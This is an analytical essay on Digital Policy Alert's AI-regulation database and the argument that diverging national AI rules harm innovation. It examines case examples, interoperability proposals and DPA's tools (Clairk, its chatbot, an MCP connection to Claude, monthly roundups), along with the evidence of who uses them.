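OpenAI's products were never officially available in mainland China, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post, so "exited" is the wrong word. Developers there used proxies to reach them until July 2024, when OpenAI began to enforce an existing policy more strictly. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) lists North Korea, Iran and Russia among the other unsupported countries, which suggests that the reason was geopolitics rather than the work of complying with local rules. OpenAI gave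 no specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, which also reports that China had long blocked ChatGPT.

None of these four cases shows a firm giving up because it faced too many different rulebooks. The European cases were about what a single law required or how regulators interpreted it. Evenett and Fritz could still count the Apple dispute as divergence, because their 2022 definition includes cases where some countries lack a law that others consider necessary. But with a definition this broad, the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that companies avoid laws they dislike, and translating between rulebooks wouldn't remove Apple's objection.

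The examples are also all very large companies, while the theory predicts that small firms suffer most. Small firms may be missing because a start-up that stays out of Brazil doesn't announce it publicly. Researchers would have to survey such firms to find out whether diverging rules kept them away.

### Innovation, competition and the uses of variety

The harm from a missing product depends on how long it is missing and what people get in return. Europeans waited for Meta's assistant, but the dispute over training also gave them better ways to keep their posts out of the model. In Apple's case, the Commission argues that an exemption would deny rival assistants an equal chance on the iPhone. It has applied the same law to Google, which must open its operating system to competing assistants by 2027, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*. A rule that delays one product might therefore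 increase competition later, if rivals use the access.

Fritz and Giardini predict that global competition will weaken if only the biggest companies can afford to operate everywhere, because only those companies will get the savings that come with size. This is reasonable, but their article does not measure the effect.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold use game theory to set out when fragmentation is harmless. In what they call "benign fragmentation", countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, and companies still operate across borders. This works when compliance is cheap and scale matters little. Training large AI models depends heavily on scale, so the second condition may not hold for them, even if it does for many applications. However, they expect governments to insist on independence over computing infrastructure and training data and to cooperate selectively elsewhere.

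Variety also lets governments learn from one another. Crum calls this "experimentalist governance", in which each jurisdiction tries its own AI rules, watches the others and copies what succeeds, because nobody yet knows which rules work. Giardini and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that governments borrow Brazil's list of information owed to users, South Korea's procedure for requesting it and the EU's exceptions. But they warned in July 2024 that experimentation would soon end, because firms would settle on the regulatory models of the largest markets.

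That hasn't happened yet. The American, European, Chinese and South Korean rules have all changed since the warning. These changes leave room for experiment, but they also mean a firm can't build for one stable standard.

Firms would need less help from governments if one large market's rules spread on their own. This is usually called the "Brussels effect". The EU's data protection law influenced laws in California and Brazil, and large companies applied parts of it worldwide. Crum doubts that the AI Act will do the same, partly because developers can separate AI products by market and the Act leaves many standards for later. Lancieri and colleagues also think it is unlikely in the short to medium term. If they are right, the Endowment's concern about lasting divergence is sound, even though its examples of the damage are weak.

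But the largest splits may have other causes. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly essay on "techno-blocs", attributes them to governments that seek control over AI by limiting exports of advanced chips, forming selective alliances and banning foreign platforms. Governments choose these measures to exclude others, so better coordination of safety rules would not remove them.

### Can divergence defeat the rules' own aims?

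Fritz and Giardini's best example concerns incident notification, the duty to tell authorities and affected people when an AI system causes harm. If a malfunction leaks customer data in several countries, each country may have its own rules on the report's deadline, contents and recipient. Brazil and the EU are also adding AI reports to those that cybersecurity and data protection laws already require. Staff then have less time to contain the leak because they are doing paperwork.

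Much of this duplication arises within each country, as Fritz and Giardini acknowledge. A firm that owed one report under each of three laws in ten countries would write thirty reports. If the ten governments agreed on a single AI report but changed nothing else, the firm would still write twenty-one. If each government instead accepted one report for all three laws, the firm would write ten, without any international agreement. Separate reports may also have a purpose, since a privacy regulator and a cybersecurity agency need different facts. The article gives no case in which notification duties slowed a repair.

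Their other example is a "false sense of security" about AI labels. Laws require labels only in certain contexts, such as deepfakes or high-risk systems, and few users know which ones. People who often see labels may start to assume that anything unlabelled comes from a human. Labelling differs between countries, so someone who reads websites from several of them is even less likely to guess correctly whether unlabelled content is AI-generated.

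The mechanism is believable, but diverging rules are only part of the problem. If every country adopted the same narrow labelling rule, users would still mistake unlabelled AI output for human work. Wider labelling would address that more directly than aligning the rules. An experiment could test how much the international differences add by showing people a mix of labelled and unlabelled content under one rule or several. Neither Fritz and Giardini nor Giardini and colleagues report such a test.

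### Bridges between rulebooks

Fritz and Giardini want governments to make their different AI rules interoperable rather than adopt a universal rulebook, which they call neither realistic nor desirable. Their model is a crosswalk, a document that matches the items in one framework to those in another. Singapore's media and technology regulator and NIST produced one that links AI Verify, a Singaporean testing toolkit, to the American Risk Management Framework. A company that has done the work for one framework can look up which parts of the other it has already covered.

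Both frameworks are voluntary, so the crosswalk doesn't show that governments can connect binding laws. It also falls short of the standard Evenett and colleagues set in 2023, when they wrote that interoperability requires some form of mutual recognition. A crosswalk shows a company where two texts overlap, but it doesn't oblige a regulator to accept work done for another country.

Participants at the April 2026 meeting said recognition would require common definitions, benchmarks and procedures for checking compliance. Evenett and colleagues had proposed trade law principles for digital services similar to those in the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which encourages countries to use international standards and recognise one another's checks on goods.

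With both routes, governments may settle on the weakest rule they can all accept. Lancieri and colleagues fear that companies could use harmonisation to push for light regulation everywhere. Some participants at the meeting noted that international standards bodies are hard for civil society and small organisations to influence. One of them preferred the word "compatibility" for laws, because "interoperability" can make a contested political choice sound like a technical necessity.

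### An argument from the trade world

The Endowment has a stake in this debate. An author's note to Giardini and colleagues' article describes the Endowment as a non-profit that "champions international openness, collaboration, and exchange". For its 2022 report, it published interviews with the head of an Asian trade centre, the president of an American trade association and a former New Zealand trade negotiator. The report's page features no privacy regulator or consumer group. The claim that officials lack information also helps justify DPA, and the ProMarket article ends by recommending DPA's tools.

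The argument's proponents are careful to defend governments' right to regulate, and they say that uncoordinated AI rules, not AI rules as such, stifle innovation. This background doesn't make their argument wrong, but it does seem to affect what they count. They list a delayed product as a harm caused by divergence and say little about what the delay achieved, though a privacy group could count the Meta case as a success.

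## How the data are published and who uses them

DPA publishes its records in several forms, from spreadsheets to chatbot answers, and most are free. These forms differ mainly in how much DPA's staff or a language model has processed the official texts.

### Downloads, alerts and threads

Digital Policy Alert's Activity Tracker is the most direct way to reach its data. Each entry in a listing has a status, a title and the date of its latest event. In one listing, for example, a French decree specifying which platforms must temporarily keep illegal content has the status "in force" and a latest event dated 7 August 2025. Readers can also export statistics, including rankings of the most active jurisdictions and policy areas, as Excel files or as CSV files, which are plain-text tables that any spreadsheet program can open.

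A public licence for DPA's data is hard to find, and being able to download the data doesn't give users permission to republish it, so a researcher who wants to republish DPA's records should ask first. Global Trade Alert's *Commercial and Distribution Licensing Framework* (2026) ties the price of commercial use to the policies, sectors and countries that a customer needs, and attribution rules apply to every use. The Endowment runs both databases, so DPA's terms may end up similar, but GTA's terms don't automatically cover DPA's data.

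People who would rather not search can get updates by email. Digital Policy Alert sends free notifications every Monday, and subscribers can customise them.

DPA's staff also compile "threads", which are curated datasets on a single policy issue, and short digests of individual countries' rules. An editor who knows the subject can include entries that lack the AI tag, such as the Korean entry on AI authorities, but the reader then depends on the editor's choices.

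### Reading the laws themselves with CLaiRK

The tracker records which laws exist and how far each has progressed. The legal texts are in CLaiRK, which Digital Policy Alert set out to build over the first half of 2024 for policymakers, lawyers, journalists and citizens trying to keep track of AI rules.

A company that wants to know how it must label AI-generated images can open the full text of a rulebook and use DPA's tags to find the clauses on watermarking. The tags come from the taxonomy behind the 2024 comparison. The company can then put those clauses beside the matching ones from another country, and the tool highlights the differences in colour. It can also ask a chatbot a question in everyday language and follow the links in the answer to the law.

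Highlighting probably helps most with nearly identical texts, such as successive drafts of one bill, where a few changed words can alter a duty. A Chinese and a European clause on labelling share so little wording that almost everything would be highlighted. The tags are more useful for that comparison because they at least group the relevant clauses.

Many legal chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Digital Policy Alert's *Clairk Chat BETA* links to the original text, which is consistent with that design, but DPA describes it as a "custom large language model" and, on its page about itself, as "trained on official source material". A model that had only learned the laws in training could misstate a clause or miss a recent amendment. Retrieval doesn't rule out misinterpretation,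 but it lets the reader check the answer against the clause.

DPA calls the chatbot "high-accuracy" and promises "top-tier accuracy", but it gives no test results to support either claim, and the chat page warns that the tool can make mistakes. Until DPA publishes a proper test, the warning is a better guide than the claims. Such a test would use questions with known answers, including some where the correct answer is that the laws leave the matter open, and count how often the linked passage supports the reply.

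One of the suggested questions, "What are the transparency requirements for AI developers?", is hard to answer well because it doesn't specify a country. Brazil's bill and the EU's AI Act have very different requirements, so a short reply has to leave out most of what a developer would need.

The chatbot also takes questions in other languages, using machine translations of English text. Someone who asks about the AI Act in German therefore gets an answer based on translated English, even though DPA's library holds the official German version. The English text of a Chinese regulation is already a translation, so a German answer about it could be two translations removed from the original.

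### From CLaiRK to Clairk

DPA later changed the spelling to Clairk and made the tools more like a workplace product. Digital Policy Alert's *Conquer digital rules with Clairk* describes daily updates, tagged full texts, and a version history that highlights changes between drafts. Clairk also links rules to related guidance and enforcement cases, which is useful because a law's text often doesn't settle how a regulator will apply it, as Meta found with the EU's data protection law.

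Digital Policy Alert's *Clairk Inbox* delivers updates from the Activity Tracker. Users choose the subjects they want to see and can open a timeline of a single rule. Teams can share a feed, discuss entries, assign tasks and set reminders. These team features suit law firms and compliance departments, which are also the most likely buyers of a professional subscription. Few private citizens need to assign work to colleagues, though the 2024 mission statement included citizens.

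Digital Policy Alert describes Clairk as free, but much of it has required registration. An earlier version of the library, *Explore Clairk's document collection*, had 12 documents open to everyone and another 785 for registered users, in 15 topical libraries. Digital Policy Alert labelled the restricted documents "premium", although the page asked only for registration.

The library of AI rulebooks was among the restricted ones. It lists 57 documents, far more than the eleven in the 2024 comparison, but it is narrower than its size suggests. Four are the EU's AI Act in German, Spanish, French and Italian. Another 24 are American, mostly bills in Congress and Californian legislation, and five are bills from the Philippines. South Korea has a single entry, for its AI Basic Act. Trade agreements take up much more of the collection than AI does, which reflects the Endowment's background in trade.

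Several texts from the 2024 comparison, including Canada's bill and the NIST framework, are not in the restricted libraries. DPA may have kept them among the 12 open documents, where readers could check the comparison's tags without registering, or it may have taken them down.

### Asking an AI assistant

The newest way to access the data is a connection for AI assistants that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications query outside databases instead of relying only on their training data. Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants* explains this for a database of American court records.

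In a 2026 email, Digital Policy Alert (DPA) told subscribers that they could now query its database through Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Claude searches for relevant DPA records and writes an answer that cites them, with the jurisdiction, economic activity, dates and official documents. DPA said setup takes less than five minutes, and the connection was free during a test period. The email is undated, but Global Trade Alert (2026) made a nearly identical announcement on 17 March.

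In a sample answer from GTA's announcement, Claude used the connection to count 610 sanctions that governments had adopted over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and split them by type, year and country. About 114 came from the EU, 98 from Britain and 83 from the United States.

Counting DPA's entries can also mislead. An assistant asked how many AI laws South Korea has passed could find three entries for the AI Basic Act and answer "three". In June 2026, an assistant asked about SB-11, the vetoed Californian bill, could have answered "adopted" and cited DPA's outdated entry. DPA promises "verified, source-cited answers", and the citation does show readers where to check. But an assistant that relies on an entry will repeat its errors, and readers have less reason to open the source when the answer is well written.

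In a demonstration, DPA asked Claude for a one-page infographic on the latest AI regulation, with the main trends and key actors. This is one of the riskier uses, because an assistant that has only the entries may not account for the growth in DPA's coverage. The database is better suited to narrower questions, such as when a particular Korean duty took effect.

### The monthly roundup

DPA's most regular public commentary is a series in the online publication Tech Policy Press. The series was already running in October 2024. It originally had a narrower purpose than the database. DPA introduced the July 2025 issue as informing US decision-makers about the other G20 countries. By October 2026, Buza and Taha were drawing on all of the jurisdictions that DPA monitors.

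Each issue opens with a paragraph on DPA's tools and a list of highlights. Four sections follow, on content moderation, AI, competition and data governance. DPA's staff arrange the news in each section by region and country, and mostly report what governments did, with little opinion.

The September 2026 issue lists these AI developments, among others:

- 20 governments and the EU adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models";
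- China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework;
- an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill entered Australia's parliament.

These events are very different. A joint call doesn't bind a company as a statute can, and the Australian bill could fail as California's AB 2930 did. Each event gets only a single phrase in the list, so readers have to follow the links to see how much each one changes.

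AI news also turns up outside the AI section:

| Development | Issue | Section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The European Commission designates ChatGPT a very large online search engine | August 2026 | content moderation |
| The Commission proposes rules on AI companions for children | September 2026 | content moderation |
| Britain's competition authority consults on a search choice screen that would include AI assistants | September 2026 | competition |
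| Türkiye investigates Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | October 2026 | competition |
| China consults on adding 23 AI technologies to its export controls | October 2026 | AI |

Someone who read only the AI sections would miss the first four. The ChatGPT designation, from the August issue, places an AI product under the extra duties of the Digital Services Act. This designation probably affects OpenAI more than many items in the AI sections do.

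The proposal on AI companions is part of the KIDS Act, which would also set 15 as the minimum age at which children could open a social media account on their own. Companion and chatbot providers would have to avoid designs that simulate human relationships in ways likely to make children emotionally dependent. They would also have to assess risks before launch and monitor for harm afterwards. By default, a chatbot could not keep a child's conversations for later use.

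To check this, a reader can click on the act's name, which leads to DPA's entry for the policy change. That entry should lead to the Commission's own text. DPA's staff say that every finding in the roundup has such a link. The September issue has one link for the minimum age and another for "safety-by-design requirements", because DPA split the proposal into separate policy changes, as it did with the Korean act. The three sentences on AI companions have no link of their own, so a reader would probably try the safety-by-design entry and then have to find the right article in the proposal.

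### The OECD's collection as an alternative

Officials looking for foreign AI rules can also use the OECD's policy navigator, which Tanner and colleagues describe as covering more than 80 countries. DPA covers fewer jurisdictions, but it tracks the whole digital economy and so includes cases like Türkiye's investigation of Google, which a collection of AI policies may leave out. The OECD describes South Korea's AI Basic Act in one entry and DPA splits it into three, so adding the two collections' totals would count the act four times. The OECD's version is easier to use for a quick account of the act. DPA is better for finding a specific duty or the date of a committee vote, and its entries link to official sources.

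### What is known about use

Digital Policy Alert says that international organisations, national regulators and corporate decision-makers regularly use its evidence, but it doesn't name them or describe what they used it for. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim, though it may well be true, since a free database with links to official texts is useful to officials.

The public evidence mostly shows attention to the tracker rather than use of it. Giardini's 2025 talk to the UN research network suggests that people there were interested in the tracker, but the published slides carry the usual notice that the views are the author's, not the UN body's. beSpacific's *Digital Policy Alert*, a blog notice about the CLaiRK test version, repeats DPA's own description almost word for word. A directory listing, like the Civic Tech Field Guide's, shows only that somebody found the tracker and thought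 others might want it.

DPA's staff write the monthly roundups in Tech Policy Press, whose editors presumably think readers value them. People who run the database also wrote the ProMarket article and the World Economic Forum piece from 2021. A story by an outside reporter that used DPA's figures would be better evidence of outside demand.

Research is a stronger form of use because researchers have to work with the entries and find out whether they are reliable. The clearest example is the 2022 report *Emergent Digital Fragmentation*, which shows that the data can support a long study. However, the economists who had proposed the tracker wrote the report, so it isn't evidence that independent researchers trust the data.

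GTA's reputation doesn't show that officials rely on DPA. In 2020 the University of St.Gallen wrote that GTA's reports attracted worldwide media attention and that the World Trade Organization used them as a reference, but DPA did not exist yet. The World Economic Forum's *St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade*, a profile of the foundation, names GTA as the foundation's main initiative and doesn't mention DPA in its summary. The two databases share an owner and a way of working, so experience with GTA may make officials more willing to try DPA.

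None of this shows that DPA influenced a law, a court ruling or a regulator's decision. Its influence would be hard to see even if it were large, because an official who finds South Korea's labelling rule through DPA will normally follow the link to the official source and cite the Korean act, which is the legal authority. DPA could make its influence easier to see by publishing its subscriber and download numbers, or by naming a few agencies willing to describe how they used the data.
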